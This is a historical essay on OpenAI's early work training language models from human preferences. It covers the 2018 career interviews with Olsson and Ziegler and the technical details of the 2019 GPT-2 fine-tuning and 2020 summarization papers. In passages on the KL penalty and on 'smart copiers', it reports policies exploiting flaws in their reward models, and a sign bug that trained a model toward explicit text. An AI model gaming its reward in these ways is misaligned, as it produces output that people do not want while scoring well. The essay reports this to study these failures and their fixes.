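Eight months later, 80,000 Hours published nearly the opposite advice in *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview with two engineers who had each left a PhD. Catherine Olsson had studied computational neuroscience at New York University for three years before joining OpenAI as a software engineer. She had since moved to Google Brain, where she worked on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly so that a model makes a mistake. Daniel Ziegler had been a research engineer on OpenAI's safety team for about four months.

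Ziegler had studied computer science at MIT, where he researched mathematical proofs that a file system would never lose data. Stanford accepted him for a PhD in machine learning although he had almost no experience in the subject. He went on leave after two weeks. He had a lot of catching up to do, a medical scare that proved to be a false alarm had added to the strain, and he had no research idea of his own that he expected to make a real difference to safety. After a couple of months off, he decided to apply for engineering jobs at OpenAI and MIRI.

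On Amodei's advice, Ziegler and a housemate spent about six weeks studying deep reinforcement learning. They read 20 to 30 of the key papers on a list by Josh Achiam of OpenAI's safety team. They also wrote their own versions of several main algorithms, including the A2C method used in the 2017 Atari experiment. Each took two to ten days. OpenAI and MIRI both offered Ziegler a job, and he started at OpenAI in May 2018 as the safety team's first research engineer.

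He and Olsson recommended engineering partly because six weeks of preparation had replaced a PhD that might have lasted six years. They also argued that a PhD student has to find a question worth several years of work, and neither of them had found one. An engineer can instead pick the most promising of the existing research programs and help carry it out. Both thought they had learned more on the job than they would have in a PhD.

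Ziegler also argued that engineers were valuable to the research. He estimated that perhaps three quarters of a machine-learning researcher's work is the same as an engineer's, such as implementing models, running experiments and fixing bugs. By taking over some of that work, he gave Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, another researcher on the team, more time to design their methods. He thought that if OpenAI had not hired him, the team would have had one fewer engineer for at least half a year. He had an obvious interest in believing that his work mattered, but Leike, a researcher, had described the same division of labor at DeepMind.

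Olsson and Ziegler both saw reasons to do a PhD. Olsson recommended it for people who badly wanted to pursue a particular project or who needed years of close guidance from an experienced researcher, and she pointed out that they could take a software job first. Ziegler thought it was hard to learn safety and research at the same time, because safety had no settled methods. He suggested that a PhD in another subject could solve that problem, citing Christiano, whose PhD was in theoretical computer science.

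Much of their disagreement with Leike came from describing different jobs. Leike was mostly describing how to become a research scientist, and he agreed that engineers could do without a PhD. They still differed on which shortage mattered more. Leike wanted people with research training, while Olsson thought a team could already make progress on some safety problems simply by adding engineers, but that others were still too poorly understood and needed researchers to work out how to approach them.

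### The test and the study plan

Olsson also wrote *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), an 80,000 Hours guide to go with the interview. Its benchmark for readiness was the ability to pass a Google software-engineering interview. Applicants also needed a technical degree or comparable experience, an interest in AI safety and, usually, a willingness to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Someone who met this standard could apply immediately for jobs that did not require machine learning, and Olsson expected a few months of study to be enough for the others.

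The plan began with an online course for people new to machine learning. The main part was at least 200 hours, or five full-time weeks, of implementing and debugging algorithms. The plan advised learners to choose a subfield that mattered to a laboratory they wanted to join, read a few dozen of its key papers and rebuild a few of the basic algorithms. They did not need to invent anything or work on safety yet. Olsson urged them to send their plan to the team they hoped to join, because people outside the field tended to prepare far more than they needed.

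She also sent them to Rahtz's post so they could find out whether they would like the work before committing to it. Ziegler's experience had been similar to Rahtz's. He and his housemate could not get their version of PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, to match OpenAI's public version. The exact way they prepared the game images turned out to matter more than the bugs they had fixed. They also lost a week because an operation in TensorFlow, the programming library they were using, did not pass a training signal back through one of its inputs, so the bonus for varied actions had no effect. They worked this out only after turning the bonus up as far as it would go and seeing nothing change.

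Implementing a paper was also a poor quick test of ability, because the time it takes varies so much. Wiblin and Harris asked about a test, which they attributed to Christiano, of whether someone could properly implement a model from a paper within a set number of hours. Ziegler said that he and his housemate, working about 16 hours a day between them, took around two days to implement a basic version of a paper and more than a week to produce a well-tuned one. Olsson remembered an OpenAI engineer who took a month to get all the bugs out of a single algorithm, and she cautioned that a slow start was not necessarily a bad sign.

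Olsson guessed that most software developers could make the move, but the evidence was thin. She and Ziegler had both succeeded, but she stressed how much luck had been involved, since OpenAI happened to be hiring when she left her PhD. Ziegler doubted that many people had tried his six-week route, and he had been able to afford months without a job. He also knew of a couple of good software engineers who had done trials with OpenAI's safety team and decided that machine learning was too painful. *Reinforcement Learning with OpenAI's Spinning Up* describes how its writer copied Ziegler's plan part-time in 2020. It took about 360 hours over six months, and the writer was pleased with the result but still felt like a beginner.

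### What prompted the advice

OpenAI published its work on GPT-2, with Ziegler as joint first author, ten months after the November advice appeared, so its results can't have prompted the advice. The 2017 experiment or the projects then in progress could have prompted it.

There is good evidence that they did at OpenAI. When Wiblin asked about his work, Ziegler began with the 2017 paper and explained that the team was now applying its idea to natural language. About four people were on that project, while the team's earlier projects had mostly had one or two, and they had no groundbreaking results yet. He also described amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by passing parts of it to others, and a model learns to imitate the whole process. He mentioned a related idea of Irving's called debate.

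The safety team had grown from two people in mid-2017 to about six, and it had just opened a job for a general software engineer with no machine-learning experience. The tasks included building a website to collect training data from people, speeding up the team's software and managing its experiments. The advertisement on 80,000 Hours also mentioned collecting data for larger language models. The job follows fairly directly from the 2017 method, because training on human judgments at a larger scale requires someone to build the labeling system.

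The other vacancies in Olsson's guide had more varied origins:

| Employer | Engineers wanted | Machine-learning experience | Connection with human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety team | Software engineer | Not required | Direct: labeling interfaces and data collection |
| OpenAI safety team | Machine-learning engineers | Required | Partial: alignment and interpretability |
| Ought | Research engineers | Not required | Related: experiments on amplification with people |
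| MIRI | Software engineers | Not required | None mentioned |
| DeepMind | Research engineers | Required | Mixed: general safety, and verification and robustness of neural networks |
| Google AI | Research software engineers | Required | Partial: one of several areas |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | Visiting research engineers | Required | Unclear: testing alignment ideas in deep reinforcement learning |

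MIRI is the clearest case of an organization recruiting engineers for reasons other than preference learning. It was hiring software engineers and had offered Ziegler a job. Olsson described its research as mathematics, such as decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose. She did not know whether or how the engineers' work was connected to that research, and neither she nor Ziegler linked it to learning from comparisons.

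Olsson's own career is another reason for doubt. She contacted OpenAI in spring 2016, more than a year before the preference experiment, and it hired her as a software engineer to work on Universe. She then built the system that measured the progress of its agents at the video game Dota 2. By 2018 OpenAI's largest engineering efforts were Dota and robotics, not safety. At Google Brain, she thought an engineer who knew TensorFlow and was able to read papers could already contribute to work on adversarial examples, and that work did not depend on reward models.

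Leike and Amodei both worked on the 2017 paper, and their different approaches to recruiting afterward are the strongest objection to a simple causal story. Within a year or so of the experiment, Leike was telling would-be researchers to get a PhD first, while Amodei was sending Ziegler a reading list and hiring him without a PhD. The experiment may have shown Amodei what an engineer could add, but he was also building up a team of two inside an organization that already hired programmers for large projects. Neither engineer gave the 2017 paper as the reason that safety needed people like them. They argued more broadly that machine learning is an experimental field and that some safety questions had become concrete enough to test.

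## 2019: Fine-tuning GPT-2 while people label its output

In September 2019, OpenAI published the language project that Daniel Ziegler had described to 80,000 Hours the year before. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the 2017 method, which had been used on games and simulated robots, to written English. They used it to train GPT-2, OpenAI's language model, on four tasks. In two of them, the model continued a passage from a book with text that was either happy or vividly descriptive. In the other two, it summarized either news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail or posts from Reddit.

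The team chose language partly for safety reasons. Amplification and debate, the methods Ziegler had talked about in 2018, need people and models to exchange complicated ideas in words. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the work, added that human judgments of text could bring criteria such as "don't lie" into training. The team also had a practical reason. Researchers often trained summarizers on automatic scores such as ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one a person wrote, and such scores are a poor stand-in for what readers want.

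### A language model as the policy

A language model gives a probability for every token, meaning a word or part of a word, that could come next in a text. To write, a program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. OpenAI had already trained GPT-2 to predict the next token of web pages. The team used a version with 774 million parameters, or weights, while the 2017 reward model for Atari had well under a million.

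Such a model is already a policy in the reinforcement learning sense. The text so far is the observation, the next token is the action, and one finished continuation or summary is an episode, with a single reward at the end. Unlike the 2017 agents, which began with random moves, GPT-2 wrote readable English from the start, so labelers had something sensible to compare.

| | Style | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
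| Prompt | 32 to 64 tokens from a book | Article or post, cut to 500 tokens |
| Output | 24 tokens | Up to 75 tokens |
| Human comparisons, main models | 5,000 | 60,000 |
| Episodes of policy training | 2 million | 2 million |
| Episodes per batch | 1,024 | 512 |

The labelers worked through Scale AI, a data-labeling company. OpenAI's software sent Scale a prompt with four outputs, and Scale returned the number of the output a labeler picked. Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four rather than the better of two because a labeler has to read and understand the prompt either way, and more options make better use of that effort.

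The Bradley-Terry formula extends easily to four options. The predicted chance that a person picks an option is exp(its score), divided by the sum of exp(score) over all four. If the scores are 2, 1, 1 and 0, the predictions are about 53, 20, 20 and 7 percent. The loss is the same as for pairs. (The formula in the paper omits its minus sign, without which training would make the predictions worse.)

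The team had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, which can carry more information. But good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted as the policy's text changed and the labelers got used to it. If most ratings were 7 or 8, careless workers could also pass the quality checks with a simple strategy.

The team built the reward model from a copy of GPT-2, because scoring English requires understanding it. They replaced the final layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into token probabilities, with a new layer that had random weights and output a single score. They trained this model with one pass through the comparisons, to keep it from memorizing them. They also rescaled its scores so that those for the original GPT-2's outputs had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

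They trained the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm that Ziegler and his housemate had struggled to reproduce in 2018. PPO collects a batch of the policy's outputs, makes several updates from it, and limits how much each batch can change the probability of any action. Here it made four updates per batch, or about 7,800 updates for a style model and 15,600 for a summarizer.

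### The KL penalty

A policy that trains only to please the reward model will find its flaws. The team therefore took away some reward whenever the policy drifted from the original GPT-2, using an idea that Jaques and colleagues had applied to music and dialogue. The total reward for writing output y in response to prompt x was:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes y, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model would have written it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the original model to write a sentence, and β is 0.1, the sentence loses about 0.3 points, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

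The average of that logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Its unit is the nat. In the happy-style task, the team let the policy drift by 10 nats. A typical 24-token continuation was then about 22,000 times as probable as it had been, which means each token became about 1.5 times as likely on average.

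The policy that earns the highest total reward gives each text a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β), the original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the score. A one-point lead in score multiplies a text's relative chances by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A string of nonsense, which the original model would almost never have written, therefore needs a very high score before the policy prefers it.

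The penalty had three uses. It kept the policy's writing varied, as an entropy bonus does. It kept the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In the style tasks, labelers judged only the style, so the team also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

To see what happened without the KL penalty, the team needed a reward they could compute exactly. They trained a separate model to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones and used it as a mock labeler, much as the 2017 team had used synthetic labels. Without the penalty, the policy produced the same nonsense for every prompt, including the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The review model gave such output a 99.97 percent probability of being positive. Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus produced different nonsense with the same score.

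Choosing β was awkward. Runs with the same β but different random starting points sometimes drifted by quite different amounts, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks the team therefore fixed the amount of drift and let a small controller adjust β:

error = (current KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the target is 10 nats and the policy has reached 11, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1 percent. At 15 nats the error would be 0.5, but the limit holds it to 0.2, so β rises by 2 percent. The controller is designed to change β slowly. At the maximum rate, β takes about 35 steps to double. The target was 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for happy writing. The summarizers used a fixed β, 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit.

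### Labeling on a schedule

If the policy changes a lot, a reward model trained only on the original GPT-2's writing has to score text unlike its training data. In 2017, this kind of mismatch had led a Pong agent to prolong rallies without scoring. So for the summaries, the team used online data collection, in which people label the policy's output while it trains. In offline collection, people label only the original model's output, before policy training starts.

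The online system had to decide how many labels were enough at each point. The team wrote this as a function of n, the number of episodes so far:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

N₀ is the number of labels before policy training begins, and N is the final total. Suppose, for example, that N₀ is 10,000 and N is 60,000. Halfway through training, n/2,000,000 is 0.5, and the last bracket is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The system then needs 10,000 + 50,000 × 0.75 = 47,500 labels. Three quarters of the later labels therefore arrive in the first half of training, when the policy is changing from its starting point. Label annealing had the same purpose in 2017.

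Before each episode, the software checked whether it had the l(n) labels the schedule required, and if not, it paused policy training until more came in. It also sent new requests to Scale whenever the total number sent fell below l(n) + 1,000. At the halfway point of the example, it would have sent at least 48,500. This kept at least 1,000 queries outstanding, so labelers always had work, though some of the samples came from a slightly older policy.

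The team trained the reward model once before the policy's first episode and 19 more times during the run, spacing the retrainings by the number of labels rather than by time. Since labels arrive fastest at the start, about half of the retrainings in the example would fall within the first 30 percent of training. Each time, the software threw away the old reward model, started again from a fresh copy of GPT-2, and made one pass through all the labels collected so far.

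At a constant rate, the software gave labelers queries that mixed two outputs from the original model with two from the current policy. The labelers' choices gave a running estimate of how often they preferred the policy's output. The software also sent 5 percent of queries to five different labelers to measure how often they agreed.

Unlike the 2017 system, this one made policy training wait for labels. That kept the reward model from falling too far behind the policy, but a slow labeling company could hold up the training of a large model.

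### What went wrong with the online system

Ziegler and colleagues ran data collection, reward-model training and policy training as one distributed system, a program spread over several machines or processes. They reported that this was much more complicated than three separate programs would have been, which slowed development, and that a bug in any part broke the whole run.

Finding the bug was hard for the same reason. The team could not easily change and test one part while the others were running. They often had to switch to offline mode, for example by training a reward model on its own, fix the problem there, and go back online until the next problem appeared.

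Scale had to rebuild much of its quality control because it was used to having more time to check work, and OpenAI's system needed answers within about 30 minutes of generating the text. Scale had a few trusted labelers judge many examples, kept those on which they agreed, and mixed these test items into its freelancers' work. It dropped freelancers who did badly on them. The test items all came from the original GPT-2, so they looked just like the real work at the start of a run but began to stand out as the policy changed. A worker could then, in principle, have told which items were tests.

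Scale also caught poor labelers late, when some of their answers might already have been used to train the reward model. The team often discovered a drop in quality only after a run had finished, sometimes well after. They had asked for quick answers even in the offline experiments, which didn't need them, because at first they believed online collection would be crucial.

The team also tried to simplify the system by sharing parameters, but this failed. The reward model and the policy both began as copies of GPT-2, so a single network with two outputs might have done both jobs. Sharing would have saved computing, and the team hoped it would also help the reward model keep up with the policy, so that the policy could not exploit it. But they had at most 60,000 labeled examples for the reward model and 2 million episodes for the policy. To stay good at scoring, the network had to train on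 the same labels many times, and it memorized them. The team tried several fixes, but none worked. Ibarz and colleagues had also found sharing unstable on Atari.

Ziegler and colleagues recommended batched data collection as a middle course for future work. The team would label a large batch, train a reward model on it, freeze that model while the policy trained, and then label a new batch from the improved policy. This would give people more time to label and check the data, and let engineers test each part separately. The blogger nostalgebraist noted in *On Learning to Summarize* (2020) that OpenAI's next summarization project worked this way.

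### The reversed reward

The project's best-known bug came from a refactor, a reorganization of code that is not supposed to change what the code does. The refactor reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the policy toward the text the reward model scored lowest.

Reversing the total reward R would normally have been a harmless failure on its own. It turns R into −r + β log(π/ρ). The first term favors bad text, but the second rewards the policy for moving away from the original GPT-2. The policy would have drifted into gibberish, and anyone who read its output would have known something was broken.

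The bug that reversed the sign of the reward also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues did not publish the faulty code, but they reported that the model still stayed close to natural language. This makes sense if the two reversals canceled out for the penalty, so that the model was trained to maximize −r − β log(π/ρ). The best policy then gives each text a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(−r/β), which favors text that GPT-2 could plausibly have written and that people would like least.

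The model was being trained on the happy-style task. The instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit or offensive continuations as strongly negative, even when the tone of the text was positive, so explicit text scored lowest. The policy quickly learned to write only explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The team called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only when training had finished. Labelers could have noticed earlier, but they could only return a number from 0 to 3, so they had to pick the best continuation even if all four were obscene. They had no way to report the problem, whereas contractors in 2017 could message the team. The labelers' honest answers may have made things worse, since each one taught the reward model more about what people found offensive, and the reversed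 policy used this.

Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any labeler stop training, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the assembly line when something is wrong. An automatic alarm might also have worked. If the run was collecting the usual mixed queries, labelers would have chosen the original model's text nearly every time, and a program could have stopped training when the policy's share of wins collapsed. This was an engineering failure, and a test of the sign after the refactor would have caught it.

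The story spread because it suggests that a similar mistake could do more harm in a more powerful system. In a forum post, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a user asked whether such a mistake in a very powerful system could lead to an outcome worse than extinction. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script by Writer, attributes the bug to a researcher's typo, although Ziegler and colleagues mentioned only a refactor and blamed no one. The bug is weak evidence about powerful systems, since it affected one experimental model that wrote short continuations. But it shows that a reward model that has learned what people want has also learned what they don't want, and that one wrong sign is enough to train a language model to produce it.

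### Success at style

For the style tasks, Scale's labelers compared the tuned models with the original GPT-2 on 1,024 book excerpts, with three people judging each one. Models tuned on 5,000 comparisons won 88 percent of the time for happy writing and 86 percent for descriptive writing. In one example, three characters walk up to the counter of a police station where a constable is reading. The original model had someone ask, "Hello, can I help you?", while the tuned model had the constable stand up and smile, "obviously pleased to see them".

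More labels hardly helped. A model trained on 20,000 comparisons beat the one trained on 5,000 only 52 percent of the time for happy writing and 53 percent for descriptive writing. A small number of labels was probably enough because GPT-2 could already tell happy text from sad text, so the comparisons only had to teach it which one to write. Labelers preferred the model trained on human comparisons to the one trained on the ready-made Amazon review score 77 percent of the time.

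The machinery for labeling during training was unnecessary for the style tasks. The offline model won half of its comparisons with the online one for happy writing and 48 percent for descriptive writing. This is a little surprising, because gathering all labels at the start had hurt performance more than any other change in the 2017 experiments. A commenter on nostalgebraist's essay suggested that the 2017 system suffered because it lacked a KL penalty to stop the policy from exploiting its reward model. That explanation fits the style results, since the penalty kept the policy near text that labelers had already judged.

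### Summaries that copied

Labelers preferred the summarizers to most alternatives by large margins. On Reddit posts, they chose the model trained online on 60,000 comparisons over the original GPT-2 96 percent of the time, and over a GPT-2 trained on human-written summaries 97 percent of the time. They also preferred it to the human-written summaries themselves on 96 percent of Reddit posts and 84 percent of news articles.

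This result was misleading because the model copied whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time on Reddit and 98 percent of the time on news. Labelers preferred an even simpler summary, the first three sentences of the text, to the model's on 55 percent of posts and 60 percent of articles.

Ziegler and colleagues called the models "smart copiers" because they chose what to copy. When summarizing Reddit posts, the model began with the first three words of the post 28 percent of the time. If the post began with a greeting or a filler word such as "okay", the rate fell to 0.2 percent. But the original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so the reward model may have taught the fine-tuned model only to copy.

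Copying did make the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 of each model's summaries from each dataset, and the copying model made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries. The GPT-2 trained on human-written summaries was accurate in only 8 and 19. Its errors often came from swapping names or joining sentences wrongly. A model trained both ways copied much less, but was accurate in only 11 and 20.

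The instructions partly explain the copying. OpenAI told labelers to mark down summaries containing information that was not in the text, which copied sentences never do, but did not tell them to mark down copying. This does not explain why labelers also preferred the first three sentences to careful human summaries. OpenAI attributed that preference to labelers wanting to work fast, since looking for copied text and selecting it was a good way to do so. OpenAI disagreed with the labelers and thought the human summaries were accurate and captured the main point better.

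On Reddit, at least, the human summaries were a weak standard, which helps explain why they lost to a few copied sentences. They were the "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") lines that people had written under their own posts, and some were jokes. One of the paper's randomly chosen examples pairs a long, thoughtful post about a singer with the reference summary "Emma music gud yes very love magic".

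The evidence that online labeling helped the summaries is also thin. The online model beat the offline one on 64 percent of Reddit posts and 65 percent of news articles, although the paper's introduction gives 71 percent for Reddit. Each model came from a single training run, because repeating a run with new human labels was expensive. In the same evaluations, the Reddit model trained on 60,000 labels won only 40 percent of its comparisons with the one trained on 30,000, so the online model's 64 percent may also be partly luck. The paper says another gap between online and offline training, in ROUGE scores on news, might be largely noise.

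### Bugs and an ambiguous task

Part of the problem was that people disagreed about which output was best. After the experiments, two authors labeled 100 queries from each of two tasks, which other labelers had already answered five times each.

| How often two people picked the same output out of four | Happy writing | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
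| An author and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |

(The main text of the paper gives 38 and 46 percent as the agreement between authors and labelers, but the detailed figures in its appendix, used here, assign those numbers to pairs of labelers.)

For happy writing, labelers agreed with the authors slightly more than with each other, as one would expect from people who understand the task the same way but are sometimes careless. For Reddit summaries, they agreed with each other more than with the authors, which would happen if many labelers shared a shortcut the authors did not use, such as picking the copy. The margins of error are about 5 points, so this is only a hint of a shared shortcut, but it fits the results.

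More labels or a better system for finding careless workers would help with random carelessness, which averages out. But if labelers share a shortcut, a reward model trained on a million of their labels would only learn to reward copying more reliably. The evaluation would not reveal this, because Scale's labelers also judged the final models. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous" for that reason.

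The team blamed the limits of their results mainly on data quality, made worse by online collection, and thought that slower batches would help. This is probably right but incomplete. With more time, someone might have read the winning summaries, seen that they were copies and changed the instructions. But even two authors who knew exactly what the project was for, and had no reason to hurry, disagreed on almost 4 queries in 10. One summary can be accurate but dull and another complete but badly written, so a person choosing among four has to decide which flaws matter most. The team also suggested changing the study's design, not just its software, by asking people for something easier to agree on, such as a description of what was wrong with a summary or a correction to it.

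The other failures were engineering problems with technical fixes. They included a broken component that stopped the run, late quality checks, a reversed sign and the missing stop button, and batched collection dealt with several of them at once. The author list is consistent with the work needing engineers. The paper lists Ziegler, the safety team's research engineer, and Nisan Stiennon first among its eight authors and marks them as equal contributors, but it does not record who built what. The acknowledgments thank Scale's staff for their work on data collection and Scott Gray for help with low-precision training, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time.

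### What an outsider could use

OpenAI released some of the code as *lm-human-preferences*, along with trained models and many of the labels. The release left out the hardest part, which was training the model while people labeled its output. It covered only offline training, included no software for collecting labels, and worked only with the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, although the labels came from runs with the larger model. OpenAI had tested training on machines with eight Nvidia V100 data-center graphics cards. It has since archived the code with a warning that it may no longer work.

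In *GPT-2 Preference Learning*, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, described how he tried to use OpenAI's released code to improve a GPT-2 that wrote music in ABC notation, which represents tunes as text. He had two Nvidia 1080 Ti gaming cards. He had to patch the code for Python 3, get around a failure when it ran on a single card, and deal with its reliance on OpenAI's cloud storage and its fixed text lengths. Since the release had no labeling tool, he wrote his own script for rating samples.

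Branwen's worst obstacle was a rule in the team's software that he could not see from the outside. In the style tasks, labelers saw continuations that ended at a period, so the software gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a period in the right place. This worked for sentences from books, but music in ABC notation rarely uses periods, so the rule penalized good and bad tunes alike and ruined training until Branwen found it. Like Rahtz's missing normalization, this fault did not stop the program from running.

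Even after the repairs, training often diverged, meaning that the policy's output degenerated and he had to start again from an earlier point. Over about 23 rounds of training and rating, he made 7,429 ratings and spent more than 40 hours. At the end, the tuned model's music won 93 of 210 comparisons against the untuned model's, or 44 percent (he gives 46), which is no better than chance.

Branwen was the only labeler and the only judge, so his case removes the ambiguity that had troubled OpenAI, since nobody could misunderstand his instructions. Commenting on nostalgebraist's essay, he doubted that label quality had been his problem and thought his reward model had needed more examples than he could give it. He expected larger models to learn from fewer examples. He had also tried letting the policy drift further from the original, to find tunes that fooled the reward model so that he could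 mark them down. The policy then found tunes that were only slightly different.

Nostalgebraist drew a more skeptical conclusion from Branwen's trouble, wondering whether OpenAI had done something right or simply had the resources to keep trying until training worked. The published results don't show which, because OpenAI did not report how many runs had failed. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) was the first careful attempt by outsiders to match the original code's results.

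## 2020: Summarization and the cost of larger models

In September 2020, OpenAI returned to summarization, the task that had gone worst in the GPT-2 experiment. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. The models had the same design as GPT-3, the much larger language model OpenAI had announced that May. Labelers preferred the models' summaries to the ones people had written, and this time the researchers and labelers mostly agreed about what made a summary good.

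The 2017 team trained an Atari agent in about a day on one graphics card. In 2020, reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter summarization model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to one graphics card running for 320 days.

### What the team changed

The team dropped news articles as training material because copying an article's first three sentences was too hard to beat as a summary. They used Reddit posts instead, where copied openings made poor summaries. From about 3 million posts, they removed nearly 20,000 exact duplicates, kept only forums that a general reader could follow, and dropped posts longer than 512 tokens. These and a few smaller filters left 287,790 posts for training the policy. To get decent human summaries, the team then kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, which left 123,169. More than half of these came from one forum, r/relationships.

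In 2019, the main summarizers had been trained with reinforcement learning directly from GPT-2. Stiennon and colleagues first trained each model to imitate the human summaries, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They then started both the policy and the reward model from the fine-tuned model.

They also collected labels in batches, as Ziegler and colleagues had recommended after their trouble with labeling during training. Each round was meant to go from labeling to a new reward model, trained on every label so far, and then to a new policy. (The paper calls this setting "offline", although people did label the output of improved policies between rounds.)

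In practice, Stiennon and colleagues trained four generations of reward model, on about 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and 65,000 comparisons, and chose which models to sample from based on what seemed best at the time. Based on the counts in the paper's appendix, fewer than a quarter of the comparisons included a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Most of the others involved only human summaries and the output of supervised models. They thought a simpler and more systematic procedure would probably have given the same results.

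The team could label so much without running PPO partly because of a substitute called best-of-N. The software draws N summaries from a supervised model, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. This needs no training, so the team could quickly get labels on summaries that the reward model rated highly. At the same average reward, labelers found best-of-N and PPO summaries about equally good. The drawback is that the model must write N summaries for each one it delivers, which takes a lot of computation when N is 512.

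The change to the value function used the most additional memory. PPO updates the policy based on whether an output did better or worse than expected, so it trains a value function to predict the reward from the text so far. In 2019, a single network served as both policy and value function. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value function its own network, as large as the policy, and started it from the reward model's weights. With a shared network, updates meant for the value function can partly destroy the abilities the policy learned in pretraining, especially early in a run. When the team compared the two designs, separate networks reached clearly higher reward.

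| | 2019 summaries | 2020 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 774 million | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion |
| Policy starts from | GPT-2 | A model fine-tuned on human summaries |
| Each judgment | Best of four | Better of two, with a degree of confidence |
| Comparisons | 60,000, collected during training | 64,832, collected in batches |
| Value function | Shares the policy's network | Has its own network |
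| Longest summary | 75 tokens | 48 tokens |
| Episodes of policy training | 2 million | 1 million |

### Four networks in memory

Policy training for the larger model used four networks of 6.7 billion parameters each. The policy writes summaries, the value function predicts their reward, and the reward model scores them. The fourth is a frozen copy of the supervised model, used to calculate the KL penalty.

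Stiennon and colleagues did not publish how much memory this took. We can estimate it roughly by assuming that all four networks sat in memory at once and that the software stored every number in 32 bits, or 4 bytes. One set of weights then takes 6.7 billion × 4 bytes, or about 27 GB. The reward model and the frozen copy need only this much, because their weights don't change during the run.

The policy and the value function need four times as much memory, because training stores three more numbers for every weight. One is the gradient, which indicates how to change the weight. The other two are running averages of the gradient and of its square, which the Adam algorithm uses to update the weight.

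| Network | What memory holds | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Weights, gradients, two Adam averages | 107 GB |
| Value function | Weights, gradients, two Adam averages | 107 GB |
| Reward model | Weights | 27 GB |
| Frozen supervised model | Weights | 27 GB |
| Total | | 268 GB |

The total leaves out activations, the intermediate results a network computes for each token, so real use could have been higher. Real use could also have been lower, because storing the two frozen networks in 16 bits would save about 27 GB, and software can score summaries in a separate step and then unload the reward model.

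No graphics card of the time had close to the required 268 GB of memory. *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a technical overview by the hardware company Lambda, reports that no single card had more than 48 GB and that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia V100s. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (2022) lists one system built from 16 GB V100s and a later one built from 40 GB A100s. Stiennon and colleagues did not name the cards they used. With 16 GB cards, they would have needed two to hold the weights of one network and 17 to hold all 268 GB.

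The same arithmetic gives about 19 GB for the 2019 summarizers, not counting the periodic retraining of their reward model. Between the two projects, the number of parameters grew almost ninefold and the estimated memory about fourteenfold. Memory grew more because the 2020 project gave the value function its own network.

When a network doesn't fit on one GPU, engineers have to spread it over several, which is called model parallelism. They can put different layers on different GPUs or split the large matrix multiplications inside each layer. OpenAI did both for GPT-3. The GPUs then have to exchange results many times in every training step, and they sit idle if the connections are slow or the work is divided unevenly.

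The summarization project could draw on people who had just solved this problem. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, lists seven people who built its large models, training infrastructure and model-parallel software. Three of them, Daniel Ziegler, Jeffrey Wu and Dario Amodei, also co-wrote the summarization paper.

### What 320 GPU-days bought

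The policy run for the larger model covered 1 million episodes of one summary each. It took 320 GPU-days, or about 27.6 million GPU-seconds, so each summary took about 28 GPU-seconds. In that time the policy wrote the summary one token at a time, and the other three networks processed it. PPO then made four passes through each batch to update the policy and the value function.

The software handled 256 summaries per batch, so each batch took about two GPU-hours, and the run needed about 3,900 batches, one after another. On 32 GPUs, the run would take ten days, plus the time lost to coordination between them. At $3 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $23,000, compared with about $25 for one Atari run in 2017. Finding a reversed sign like the one in 2019 only at the end of the run would be expensive.

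Runs this large also leave less room for trial and error. For each supervised model and reward model, the team tried at least seven learning rates, the setting that controls how far each update moves the weights. They also trained each reward model 3 to 10 times from different random starting points and kept the best, because the starting weights and the order of the data affected the result. For PPO, they chose the learning rate through "small amounts of experimentation and rough model size extrapolation".

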